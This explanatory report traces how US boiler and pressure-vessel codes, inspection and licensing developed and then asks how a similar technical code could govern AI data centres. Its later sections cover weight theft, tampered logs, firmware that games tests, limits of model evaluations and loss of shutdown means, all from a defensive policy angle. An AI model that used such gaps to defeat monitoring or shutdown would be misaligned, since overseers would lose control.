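# Certified technical standards for AI compute and deployment infrastructure

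## How pressure equipment is certified, from the steel to the permission to operate

A technical code is a detailed set of engineering requirements that a law makes binding, usually by naming a published standard. In the United States, such a code governs boilers, which heat water or another liquid under pressure, and pressure vessels, which are closed containers whose pressure comes from another source. Both can burst, so for about a century American states have controlled them with written design rules, certified steel, inspectors who do not work for the manufacturer, and a certificate that the owner needs to run the equipment. A separate part of the code covers components of nuclear power plants.

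A similar system might govern the chips, data centres and software that companies use to train and run AI models, though how well it worked would depend largely on two differences. Boilers mostly fail by accident and one at a time, whereas someone may cause an AI failure deliberately, and a single flaw may be present in every copy of a chip or program. An inspector can also learn much more by looking at a pressure vessel than by looking at a computer.

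Conformity assessment is any testing, inspection or audit that shows whether a product, site or organisation meets stated requirements. Inspection is the part in which a qualified person examines the equipment or watches the work. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that the product, site or organisation meets the requirements. Accreditation is the approval of the bodies that test, inspect or certify. A licence is government permission that an activity legally requires, and the government can attach conditions to it or withdraw it. People in the boiler trade use "certificate" for several of these, and the "certificate of inspection" that a state gives an owner is in effect a licence.

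### From the Grover explosion to a national code

On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Much of the wooden factory collapsed, the rest burned, and 58 people died. Accounts of the number injured range from 117 to 150.

*The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010), a reprint of an April 1905 article by the boiler's insurer, the Hartford Steam Boiler company, reports that the boiler passed a water-pressure test in the maker's shop in 1891. Hartford's inspector examined it on 28 December 1904 and found no defect. Hartford blamed the explosion on a crack in a riveted seam where one plate lapped over another. Such a crack starts on the hidden faces where the plates touch, so it can't be seen and doesn't leak until it breaks through.

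Hartford had an interest in that finding, since its own inspector had passed the boiler. But the five boiler experts at the inquest, two of them state inspectors, agreed that no known test would reveal such a crack. The National Board, the association of chief boiler inspectors, wrote in its 2005 bulletin that the boiler overheated. But the fusible plug, a safety device that melts when the water falls too low, was intact in the wreck, which fits poorly with overheating. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and laid the moral blame on whoever had devised that type of boiler.

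Massachusetts lawmakers took two years to set up a Board of Boiler Rules. Boiler builders who sold across state lines soon had to satisfy several sets of rules. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an industry campaigner who had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private professional body, formed a committee to write a single code for everyone. Its members included two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors.

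The code's first edition was published in 1915 as one book of 114 small pages. According to ASME, the code now fills 28 books, and more than 800 volunteers work on it. Separate sections cover power boilers, materials, heating boilers, pressure vessels, welding and the examination of finished metal. Twelve of the books cover nuclear plant components, although manufacturers registered only 579 nuclear vessels in fiscal year 2005, out of about 1.4 million registrations of all kinds. The number of rules has depended much more on the harm a failure could cause than on the number of vessels.

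ASME cannot require anyone to follow its code, but states can, by adopting it by reference. In Massachusetts, a state statute tells the Board of Boiler Rules to write rules or adopt those of a recognised engineering organisation. The Board's *522 CMR* (January 2025) lists the standards it adopts, each with its year, including the 2021 ASME code. In the National Board's digest of boiler laws, the 2022 entries for Alabama and Alaska name the 2017 and 2013 editions respectively, while the Canadian province of Alberta adopts changes as soon as they appear. A legislature that names an edition keeps control over what becomes law, but it then enforces rules that engineers have already revised.

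Adoption took far longer than the writing. South Carolina was the last state without a pressure equipment law, and it passed one in 2005, on the twentieth attempt in thirty years. Commercial users had opposed every earlier bill, and supporters got this one through by leaving pressure vessels out and covering boilers only. (ASME's history still counts 49 of the 50 states as adopters, possibly an old figure.)

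A code also needs people to enforce it the same way everywhere. In December 1919, Ohio's chief boiler inspector and six colleagues from other jurisdictions founded the National Board for that purpose, under the motto "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". It examines and commissions inspectors and keeps the register of vessels.

### One vessel, from drawing to service

The manufacturer bears the cost of a vessel's certification until the vessel leaves the shop, and the owner bears it from then on.

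| Step | Who does it | Who pays | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Manufacturer holding ASME's authorisation | Manufacturer | No stamp; a state board may consider an unusual design |
| Steel | Mill tests it; manufacturer matches report to plate | Manufacturer, in the price | Manufacturer rejects the plate |
| Welding | Qualified welders, with an inspector checking | Manufacturer | Repair, then the same examination again |
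| Pressure test | Manufacturer, with the inspector present | Manufacturer | Repair and retest |
| Stamp and data report | Manufacturer signs, inspector countersigns | Manufacturer | States that require the stamp refuse the vessel |
| Registration | Manufacturer files with the National Board | Manufacturer | No registration number |
| First inspection | State inspector, in Massachusetts | Owner | No operating certificate |
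| Periodic inspection | State or insurer's inspector | Owner, by fee or premium | Repair order, or loss of the certificate |

The manufacturer first needs a certificate of authorization from ASME to use the code stamp. Clauses from an older edition of the power boiler rules, published by the Wisconsin Legislature, prohibit any organisation from taking responsibility for code construction without that certificate. The organisation that stamps the complete boiler is also responsible for parts made by others, and must obtain proper code certification for work done outside its control.

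Certification starts with the design. The code gives rules for calculating how thick the metal must be for a given pressure and temperature. If no rule fits and nobody can calculate the strength with reasonable accuracy, the manufacturer has to build a full-sized sample and test its strength with water pressure.

The calculation is only as good as the figure for the strength of the steel, and two plates of very different quality can look identical. So the mill issues a material test report, the document that ties a batch of metal to its measured composition and strength and follows it into the finished part. Markings on the plate match the report. (People have falsified such reports, and a forged one can defeat much of what comes later.)

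Then the shop cuts, forms and welds. The welders and their written procedures must first pass qualification tests. An authorized inspector, a qualified person employed by an accredited agency and not by the manufacturer, follows the work. The agency may be a state or city inspection office, a Canadian province, or a company that insures boilers, though Massachusetts defines it as an insurer. At stages called hold points, the shop must stop until the inspector signs off, because later work covers earlier work. For certain corner joints in plate more than half an inch thick, the shop must examine the finished weld with magnetic particles or a penetrating dye, both of which show fine cracks. If it finds a crack that affects safety, it repairs the spot and repeats the examination that revealed it.

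The shop gives the completed boiler a hydrostatic test, filling it with water and gradually raising the pressure to at least one and a half times the maximum allowed in service. Water stores far less energy than steam or air, so a failure is less dangerous. During the test, the general stress in any part may not exceed 90 per cent of the yield strength given in the material report, which is the stress beyond which the metal stays bent. The shop may then lower the pressure to the working maximum and hold it there for the close examination.

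If everything passes, the manufacturer stamps the boiler and signs a data report, which records what it built and to which rules. The manufacturer's signature certifies that it complied with those rules, and the inspector countersigns to confirm this. The manufacturer then files the report with the National Board, which had 59 million reports on file by the time of Brennan's centenary history.

Safety valves follow a lighter procedure. Manufacturers make them in lots, and an employee whom the manufacturer has trained and certified reviews the papers and signs the certificate for each lot. Identical valves from one lot can share an entry. An outside body still certifies how much steam the valve type can release, but no independent inspector has to countersign for every valve.

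The owner of a vessel that meets the code still needs permission to use it. In Massachusetts, a state inspector carries out the first inspection of every steam boiler and pressure vessel and wires a numbered metal tag to it. The certificate then lasts for a limited time, which in Alabama is 12 months for power boilers and 24 months for heating boilers and pressure vessels. Alabama charges $60 to $120 to inspect a power boiler, depending on its size, and $50 for the certificate, which is little compared with the cost of the equipment. Alaska accepts reports from insurers' inspectors in place of its own, and an insurer that suspends coverage because of a dangerous condition must tell the state.

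In Massachusetts, an inspector who judges a boiler dangerous takes away its certificate, and the owner must permanently disconnect its fuel, power and pipework. Other states have milder measures. South Carolina's officials can set a date for repairs or order a temporary shutdown, and each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $5,000. Alabama's inspectors lock the equipment and charge $500 if someone cuts off the lock.

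Approval covers the vessel as the data report describes it, so raising the permitted pressure counts as an alteration even without any physical change. New editions of the code seldom affect old equipment. A boiler that met the rules when its owner installed it may generally stay in service if the owner maintains it.

### What each instrument can catch

Four separate instruments are at work here: the code, the certification of materials, inspection by a third party, and the licence.

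The Grover boiler is the best example of why the code comes first. It had been inspected for fourteen years, but the danger lay in a permitted design, which an inspector has no authority to fail. Only a rule about how to build seams could have removed the hazard, and it would have done so for every new boiler at once. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old steam engines, warns that visual inspection and most pressure tests still miss lap-seam cracks, and that a badly run pressure test can make them worse. A code, however, cannot show whether anybody followed it, and it can only cover failures known when it was written.

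Material certification checks the steel while it is still a plate and a laboratory can cut a piece from it to test. This matters because a vessel made of the wrong steel may hold one and a half times its working pressure on the day of the test and crack years later from heat, cold or corrosion. The material report covers only the plate, so inspectors have to check for problems such as a poor weld between two good plates or a wall that has thinned after ten years of service. Inspectors can see what people actually did, which neither the code nor a steel certificate shows, but only during their visits.

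A licence gives the regulator leverage over the owner and a record of who is running what equipment and where, though it does not detect defects. Without it, an inspector who found a dangerous boiler could only write to the owner. Licensing also affects how people run the equipment, which is now the source of most problems. The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) lists low water, operator error and poor maintenance as the leading causes over five years. All three can cause incidents even when the design and steel have no flaws. Massachusetts licenses both boilers and the engineers who run them, while Alaska does not require operators to hold a licence.

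### The accident record

Hartford's records show 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in 1881. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159 explosions for the same year, so the count is uncertain. For 1887, the period handbook *Steam* gives 198 explosions and 652 people killed or badly wounded, and its ten-year average is about the same.

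A century later the National Board counted 2,612 incidents in North America in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996. An "incident" need not be an explosion or anything close to one, so the higher count almost certainly doesn't mean the equipment had become more dangerous. Injuries make a fairer comparison. The Board reported one injury for every 27 incidents in 1996, or about 77 people across North America, against 555 in the United States alone in 1880. There was also far more equipment. In fiscal 2005 alone, manufacturers registered about 153,000 new boilers and 1.2 million new pressure vessels. Different people collected the two sets of figures under different definitions, but the risk per vessel has plainly fallen by a large amount.

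It is much harder to say how much of that fall the code caused. ASME calls the safety record of code-built equipment outstanding, but it wrote the code and so is not an independent source. Brennan's chronology includes many other possible causes. Hartford insured and inspected boilers from 1866, and the manufacturers' association voluntarily adopted the company's standards in 1889. Steel had replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900. Welded drums, X-ray examination of welds and reliable flame controls all arrived in the 1930s. The code then adopted some of these improvements and spread them, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs, even in principle.

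South Carolina went without a law for ninety years after the first code, but it can't serve as a comparison because no law required anyone to report accidents, so it had no accident statistics. The National Board argued in a 1997 article that inspection prevents accidents, since inspectors find far more violations than there are incidents. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many of those violations would have led to an accident.

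The best statistical evidence concerns an earlier law and a different kind of boiler, the kind used on steamboats. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) studied steamboats on the western rivers between 1825 and 1860, a period with two federal safety laws. Explosions per million person-miles fell from about 0.080 in 1825 to 0.008 in 1852, but regulation contributed little to the decline. The law of 1838 had no measurable effect. It sent inspectors aboard twice a year without telling them what to look for, and their only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner.

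The 1852 law, by contrast, required an annual hydrostatic test at one and a half times working pressure, iron plate stamped with its quality, licensed engineers, and inspectors paid by the government. After allowing for the existing trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board, Langlois and colleagues' main estimate implies roughly 65 per cent fewer explosions per person-mile. Projecting the earlier trend forward, they expected 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853, but the actual rate was 0.0022. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with a projected rate of 0.0037 and an actual rate of 0.0022.

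This is a first draft based on eight years of data after the law, and it notes that something else may have changed at the same time. Still, inspection had no measurable effect under the law that set no standard. The law that combined inspection with a defined test, marked materials and licensed operators probably had a large effect, in addition to an improvement that was already under way.

### What an AI data centre contains

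An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The central component is the AI accelerator, or AI chip, which is built for the arithmetic that these models need. A server holds several accelerators, fast memory and an ordinary processor that manages them, and a rack holds a stack of servers. One accelerator is far too slow to train a large model, so a high-speed network of switches and cables connects thousands of them to work on one job.

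Almost all the electricity that goes into the chips becomes heat. Much of the building consists of equipment that supplies power, such as transformers, backup batteries and generators, or removes heat, such as pumps and chillers. In many new data halls, liquid also runs through plates fixed to the chips. Ordinary engineering codes already cover this equipment. The Massachusetts boiler rules also cover refrigeration and air conditioning, so a data centre's chillers there may carry the same kind of numbered tag as a boiler.

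Software and data have no counterpart in a boiler house. Each accelerator, network card and server board contains firmware, low-level software that starts and controls the component and that the manufacturer can revise after sale. The model itself is a set of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. They fit on a handful of storage drives, and anyone who copies them has the model.

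Training produces a model's weights. Over weeks or months, the accelerators process enormous quantities of text, images or practice tasks and adjust the weights slightly after each batch. In deployment, the operator loads copies of the finished weights onto smaller groups of chips, which answer requests from users. The deployment system consists of the servers, the software, the controls on who may use the model, the barriers that keep it away from other systems, and the monitoring of what it does. The same accelerators can often do either job, and a rack that is training a model looks much like one that is answering questions. The operator can also replace the weights or the firmware over the network with no visible change to the equipment.

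## Which AI failures a technical code can and cannot govern

A boiler code works because engineers can measure something in the shop that tells them how the vessel will behave in use. For many of the properties that people would like to certify in AI systems, no such measurement exists. Five questions help to separate the properties that suit a certificate from those that don't:

1. Do engineers understand how the thing fails?
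2. Does a measurement made before service predict whether it will fail?
3. Can an outsider repeat the measurement and get the same result?
4. Does the property persist after the measurement?
5. Does anyone gain by defeating the test?

Some answers matter more than others. If a property fades with time, a regulator can order repeat inspections, but repeating a test that measures the wrong thing won't help. Certification is still possible when somebody gains by defeating the test, but the test then has to work on people who are trying to cheat, which makes it slower and more expensive.

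### Why a boiler passes

Engineers know how pressure vessels fail. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition of the ASME Boiler* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022), a study for the US pipeline regulator, lists eight ways, including buckling, bursting, brittle fracture, slow stretching at high temperature (creep), fatigue from repeated loading, and cracking from corrosion.

The theory of bursting under steady pressure is simple. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress around the wall equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall's thickness. A designer who knows how much stress the steel can take can therefore calculate how thick the wall must be, and the code sets the allowable stress well below the point of failure. At temperatures too low for creep, the allowable stress for boilers and ordinary pressure vessels is essentially either two-thirds of the yield strength or the tensile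 strength (the stress at which the metal breaks when pulled) divided by 3.5, whichever is lower.

Suppose a steel breaks at 490 megapascals and yields at 260. The design limit based on breaking strength is 140 megapascals and the one based on yield is about 173, so the designer must use 140. A boiler's hydrostatic test, at 1.5 times working pressure, raises the stress to 210 megapascals, which is below the test limit of 234 (90 per cent of yield). Ordinary pressure vessels must be tested at a minimum of 1.3 times working pressure, which would raise the stress to 182 megapascals. In service, a boiler's safety valves must keep the pressure within 1.2 times the working maximum, so the test is more severe than anything the boiler should meet later.

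The hydrostatic test reveals leaks, and gross distortion from a design error, poor steel or a bad weld, but it does not measure the pressure at which the vessel would burst. Lower and colleagues point out that the code has no method for calculating that pressure, and a manufacturer who wants the figure has to burst a sample. Confidence that the vessel is far from bursting comes mainly from the margin in the design rule. Experiments support that margin. In the 1970s the University of Kansas burst vessels built under a separate division of the code, and the theoretical margins for those without sharp notches ranged from about 2.8 to 3.2. So the prediction depends on a theory and a certified strength as well as the test, which alone would show only that the vessel withstood the test pressure once.

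An outsider can repeat all this with a pump and a gauge. The boiler rules published by the Wisconsin Legislature require gauge markings far enough apart for both the operator and the inspector to see when the water reaches the required pressure. Some states also limit the test pressure. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Hydrostatic pressure tests* caps it at 1.25 times working pressure, except where the ASME code provides otherwise.

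Boilers do less well on persistence. For hot parts, ASME accounts for the stress that would rupture the steel after 100,000 hours, a little over eleven years. But its code requires no corrosion allowance and leaves users and designers to judge how the contents will affect the wall. This is partly why owners need periodic inspections.

A manufacturer can save money by using thin plate or forging a report, but the plate's thickness doesn't change during an inspection. Software can be written to behave differently when it is tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it.

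### The same questions for AI infrastructure

| Property | Do engineers understand the failure? | Does a measurement before service predict it? | Can an outsider repeat it? | Does it persist? | Who gains by defeating the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and fire safety | Yes: overheating, short circuits, smoke | Largely: load, insulation and alarm tests | Yes, with standard instruments | Until parts wear or the owner adds equipment | Owners who save on upkeep |
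| Chip performance | Yes: it follows from the circuits and their speed | Yes: run a standard calculation | Yes, on a sample chip | Mostly, but firmware can change the speed | Sellers, if a rule sets a limit |
| Chip authenticity | Yes: counterfeits, swaps and altered designs | Partly: a secret key can prove identity, but not that every circuit is as approved | Identity yes, full design not reliably | Yes, unless someone swaps or alters the chip | Counterfeiters, smugglers and spies |
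| Protection of weights against theft | Partly: known routes, and flaws nobody has found | No: a trial attack can find a hole but can't show there are none | Yes, but a second team may find different holes | No: staff, software and attackers change | Rivals, criminals and states |
| Chip location | Yes: someone moves the chip | No: the owner can move it the next day | Yes on a visit; at a distance only with trustworthy equipment | No | Smugglers and their customers |
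| Workload being run | Partly: the arithmetic is plain, its purpose is not | No: the operator chooses the job later | Only with trustworthy records, code and data | No: it can change in minutes | Operators who break a limit |
| Behaviour of the model | No general theory | Weakly: tests cover few of the possible situations | Yes, with access, though results depend on the method | No: instructions, tools and updates change it | Developers seeking approval, and users evading safeguards |

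A technical code can govern electrical and fire safety about as well as it governs boilers. It can also govern chip performance well, until a regulator uses performance as a threshold. Sellers then profit from chips that run faster in use than in the test, so the laboratory needs to examine the firmware as well as the speed.

A chip's authenticity is hard to verify. A genuine key inside a chip shows who issued the key, but not whether someone has altered the circuits around it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, lists comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an open research problem. A steel mill can test a plate by cutting a piece from it and pulling until it breaks, but a chip has billions of parts, and a small alteration that matters may have no effect in an ordinary test.

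Existing security practice is extensive but poorly suited to protecting model weights. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train the most advanced models. It finds that the standards are effective in the settings they were written for, which do not include training clusters. During a long training run, the operator regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model, so that a fault doesn't waste weeks of work. Each checkpoint is a portable copy that could be stolen, and the standards give too little guidance on protecting it. The fast network between accelerators also lacks the points at which ordinary security tools inspect traffic.

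Location and workload fail the second question because they depend on how a chip is used, so they cannot be measured before it enters service. A regulator can set conditions on them and check compliance later, but cannot certify them in advance.

Model behaviour is the area a technical code is least able to govern. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes the science of evaluating models as nascent and notes that new capabilities can surprise a model's own developers. Developers can learn a lot by running more and harder tests, but they have nothing like the safety factor of 3.5 used for pressure vessels. Once a vessel has held at 1.5 times its working pressure, engineers can use theory to infer a good deal about how it will behave at lower pressures. No theory lets developers predict how a model that has refused a thousand dangerous requests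 will respond to the next one, which may use different words or come halfway through a long task.

### An adversary in place of wear

Corrosion thins a vessel's wall at a rate engineers can estimate from older vessels, and publishing the inspection schedule doesn't speed it up. An attacker, however, reads the schedule, looks for the weakest point and tries another method when the first fails.

Security engineers have long treated this as a separate problem from reliability. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes reliable software as software that works on "Murphy's computer", where errors happen at random. He describes security, in a phrase borrowed from Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, as "programming Satan's computer", where an opponent has arranged for the machine to give wrong answers at the worst possible moment. A flaw in a security protocol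 can go unnoticed for years after publication, even when the protocol consists of only two to five messages between two computers.

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that an observer can show a system is insecure by breaking into it, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Security testing therefore has no equivalent of a hydrostatic test. If a team of hired attackers fails to steal the weights in a month, the result shows only that this team, using these methods, failed in that month.

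This also affects how a code grows. In a talk on the paper, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley argued that people can always find reasons to add a countermeasure, while no observation can prove one unnecessary, so the requirements only accumulate. Pressure equipment is different because engineers can calculate stresses and burst samples to argue about whether a smaller safety margin is enough. The ASME code, for example, divides tensile strength by 3.5 for ordinary vessels but by only 2.4 for one class built under its alternative rules. A security committee that wanted to drop a rule would have no comparable calculations or tests to cite.

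Herley's claim is about arbitrary systems, which leaves room for some assurance about particular ones. For a small and carefully written program, mathematicians can sometimes prove that it never does certain things, provided the hardware works as described. A technical code can also specify an attacker and require defences against that attacker's known methods. Both are useful, but the proof covers only the properties that someone thought to list, and the specified attacker may be more capable than the committee supposed.

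### Computation leaves no visible trace of its purpose

A boiler wall thins over years of use, and an inspector can see the wear, but an accelerator shows no comparable trace of the jobs it has run. It multiplies and adds numbers in much the same way for a weather forecast, a translation service or a model that finds security flaws in other people's software. The next job overwrites the memory, and the only files and logs that remain are those the operator chose to keep.

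Electricity use, heat and network traffic show roughly how hard the chips are working, and patterns in them may help to distinguish one kind of job from another. They are much better evidence of how much computing was done than of what it was for. If a meter showed that a hall had run at full power for three months, somebody would still have to explain what it was doing. Baker and colleagues think that several technical methods could eventually check such explanations, but they expect operators to be able to evade these methods until research has advanced a good deal.

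Someone with full access to the program and its data still could not always tell how people would use it. Two laboratories could train the same model on the same biological data, one to design vaccines and the other to design a pathogen.

A boiler code can ignore what the steam is used for because the hazard is pressure in the vessel, which a safety valve can limit. With AI, the hazard is often the use itself, so equipment rules can govern it only indirectly.

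### One flaw in every copy

Suppose, for illustration, that a town has 1,000 boilers and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest. Suppose also that a data centre has 1,000 servers with the same flaw, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something triggers the flaw and every server fails.

For the boilers, the chance of exactly *k* failures is C(1000, *k*) × 0.001^*k* × 0.999^(1000 − *k*), where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* boilers out of 1,000. The two fleets have the same average number of failures, but their results are very different.

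| In one year | 1,000 independent boilers | 1,000 servers with one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| No failures | 37 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| One to nine failures | 63 per cent | Cannot happen |
| Ten or more failures | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| All 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

A bad year is roughly 10,000 times as likely for the servers as for the boilers. Both fleets average the same number of failures, so an insurer who pays a fixed sum per failure would expect to pay the same amount for each over the long run. But a town can cope with one broken boiler by borrowing heat from next door, whereas the next server can't take over for a broken one if it has failed too. When harm grows faster than the number of failures, the equal averages don't reflect the greater expected harm from the servers.

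Real servers fall between the two cases, but even a small shared risk greatly raises the chance of many failures. If a tenth of each server's yearly risk came from a common flaw and the rest were independent, the chance of ten or more failures would still be about 1 in 10,000.

The shared flaw also makes it hard to learn from experience, because a regulator could infer very little from a clean record. Over ten years, the boilers would produce about ten failures, enough for engineers to estimate the rate and study the causes. The servers would have a 99 per cent chance of no failures. If the true risk were ten times higher, the boilers would produce about a hundred failures and everyone would notice, but the servers would still have a 90 per cent chance of none.

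Nuclear regulators met this problem when plants replaced analogue controls with digital ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a common-cause failure as one in which several systems, usually identical, fail for a shared reason. It warns that a design defect can stay hidden through rigorous development and testing until an unusual event triggers it. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* (Dorman, 2022), NRC staff told the commissioners that there was too little experience to estimate the probability of such failures reliably. The staff therefore declined to accept the argument that good design had made a shared failure less likely as a basis for approving important safety systems. They preferred to assume a deliberately pessimistic probability and assess how much harm would follow.

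The traditional approach, under a 1993 policy, was that if a shared digital failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a backup that was unlikely to fail for the same reason. Dorman asked the commissioners to accept other measures in some cases, but his proposal kept the rule that operators must have separate displays and manual controls for the critical safety functions.

The second system should be a backup. If a data centre instead bought 500 servers of each of two designs, each with its own flaw and the same 1 in 1,000 risk, the chance of a mass failure would double to about 1 in 500, though each failure would take out only half the fleet. If the second design could do the whole job of the first, the service would be lost only if both failed. The chance of that is 1 in a million a year if the flaws are independent. For an AI data centre, the most valuable backup may be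 a way to cut power or network connections that does not depend on the servers' firmware.

All this assumes that chance triggers the flaw. *Schneider on Security* explains that physically separate copies of a computer tend to fail independently, but that an attack which works on one will probably work on the rest. Extra copies therefore do little against an intruder. Operators' dependence on a small number of AI hardware suppliers makes this worse. The Foundation for American Innovation also warns that an intruder who gets into the management systems staff use to control servers and update firmware can spread across a whole cluster.

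### Certification without a pressure test

Information security and aviation software both have working certification systems, though neither has a test like the one used for boilers. In information security, auditors check whether an organisation has suitable controls and follows them. They look at who can reach sensitive data, how quickly staff fix known flaws, and whether anyone reads the logs. An organisation with a good audit report is less likely to lose data through carelessness, but it may still be unable to keep out a capable state attacker.

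Aviation goes further. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the DO-178C standard, which requires more evidence for software whose failure would have worse consequences. For the most critical software, the developer must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and must show that the tests exercised the code thoroughly. The FAA approves the software as part of a particular aircraft, and changes need review.

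This method works because someone can write down what the software should do. When the requirement is wrong, the method can miss the error. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after certified flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Every aircraft of the type had the same design, and regulators grounded the fleet.

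Much of an AI data centre's software could be certified this way, including the firmware, the access controls and the programs that record who did what. The model itself could not, because engineers cannot identify which weights implement a given requirement. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for certifying the system around a model but a poor one for certifying the model's behaviour.

### Whether rules about equipment can reduce harm

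A critic could accept that a code might make data centres more secure and still reject the analogy with boilers. Engineers can calculate or test each step that links the thickness of a boiler plate to a worker's death. No accepted theory links the properties of a chip or a building to the harm a model does. More computing power generally produces more capable models, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the relationship between the computing used in training and a model's performance is not well understood. Better algorithms also get more out of the same chips, so a limit on computing power that looks sensible one year may miss dangerous models the next. How much harm a capable model does also depends on who uses it and what stops them.

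A 2023 American executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the government reversed it in January 2025. The threshold was easy to state, but the order never required companies to run any particular test for danger. Baker and colleagues accept that proving a model was trained with fewer than a given number of operations does not show that the limit addresses the risk. A data centre could meet every clause of a hardware code and still serve a model that helps someone make a weapon. The certificate might even do harm if the public thought it covered the model.

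The objection defeats any claim that certified equipment makes AI safe. It is less effective against using the code more modestly, to secure the conditions other safeguards rely on. Suppose a developer finds that a model can help with cyberattacks, so it restricts who may use the model and monitors their requests. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without either safeguard. An intruder who can alter the logs can hide misuse, and an operator who has lost control of the management network may be unable to shut anything down. Engineers can write requirements against each of these failures without a theory of how models cause harm.

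The same applies to rules that governments have not yet agreed on. Baker and colleagues observe that much of the verification work is the same whichever rule a state wants to enforce, because an inspector has to establish which model, data and code the operator used before anyone can run the right tests on them. Reliable chip identities and records would therefore be useful even if the tests changed every year.

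The value of a technical code for AI infrastructure depends on other safeguards. If a developer's evaluation misses a dangerous capability, a secure data centre will protect the dangerous model just as it would a harmless one. If the developer is breaking the rules, security measures that keep outsiders away may make the violation harder to discover. The case for a code is therefore strongest where the risk is theft, tampering or the loss of a working means of shutdown. Its certificate would have to list the attackers and failures it covers and state when it expires, since the protection may become inadequate while the building is still in use.

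## Writing a mandatory code for AI data centres

The committee that ASME formed in 1911 to write a boiler code could start from rules that insurers and manufacturers had used for more than twenty years. A committee for AI data centres would also have plenty of existing text to work from. It would find it harder to decide how capable an attacker to plan for, whether to require particular equipment or a particular result, who votes on the wording, and how often to revise the code.

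### The starting text

Four general standards cover much of what a mandatory code would need. ISO/IEC 22237, an international series on data-centre facilities, covers the building, power, cooling, cabling and physical security. TIA-942, from the US Telecommunications Industry Association, covers similar matters and rates sites from 1 to 4, where a site rated 4 keeps running through any single equipment fault. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a management standard, an organisation assesses its own risks and chooses measures to match, and an auditor checks that it follows its own plan. SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls, such as requiring two people to approve a dangerous command.

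TIA-942 ratings mostly reflect how well a site stays in operation, so a site with the best rating could still have its model weights stolen. ISO/IEC 27001 makes a poor legal minimum because two certified companies may have chosen quite different protections. SP 800-53 is easier to turn into law because each control has its own number and wording, with blanks that a regulator could fill in for details such as how often to run a test.

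The Foundation for American Innovation found further gaps in the general standards. The standards provide no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a training run, so two operators might report the same attack in different ways. Monitoring tools made for office networks may not keep up with the traffic in a training cluster. Operators may also hesitate to isolate a compromised cluster because idle chips are expensive. Outside classified sites, few standards deal properly with the stray electromagnetic signals that computers give off, and a well-equipped spy can recover data from these signals.

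The Foundation recommends a control overlay, a document that adapts a general catalogue to one kind of system and leaves the rest of the catalogue in force. The overlay would start with the controls that SP 800-53's companion volume lists for high-impact systems. This approach also has a legal advantage, because federal law already requires US agencies to apply SP 800-53 to most of their systems, and cloud companies that host agency data must meet some of its controls under the FedRAMP programme. Auditors therefore know the text, and many large operators already comply with part of it.

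NIST has started work that a mandatory code could build on. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, divide an AI data centre into four zones: computing, storage, management, and an access zone through which users and outside data enter. A code could use these zones to specify where each clause applies. Guo and Tomlinson also compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay, and some of the differences would affect how a code is drafted. For instance, hardware in the largest AI clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, so a clause requiring work to stop after every fault would make those clusters unusable.

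NIST's initial draft is an analysis, and an inspector could not measure compliance with advice such as strengthening the access zone or keeping people in charge of critical decisions. The draft also leaves the building, the power and cooling equipment, the staff and the supply chain to separate work. NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026.

ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) is closer to the form of a code. ETSI, a European standards organisation, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The "shall" clauses require designers to disable debugging ports after manufacture, prohibit remote access by accounts with unlimited privileges, and provide secure boot, which checks the start-up software before running it. But ETSI only recommends checking, before a model is used, that nobody has altered it. It requires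 logs to be protected against unauthorised access but only recommends storing them so that nobody can change them, so an administrator with authorised access could rewrite them without breaching a requirement.

A legislature would also need to check a specification's references to other documents. ETSI's specification requires support for a second ETSI document, on transparency, but doesn't name an edition, so under ETSI's rules the latest edition applies. A law that adopted the specification would give legal force to future versions of the transparency document that no legislator had seen.

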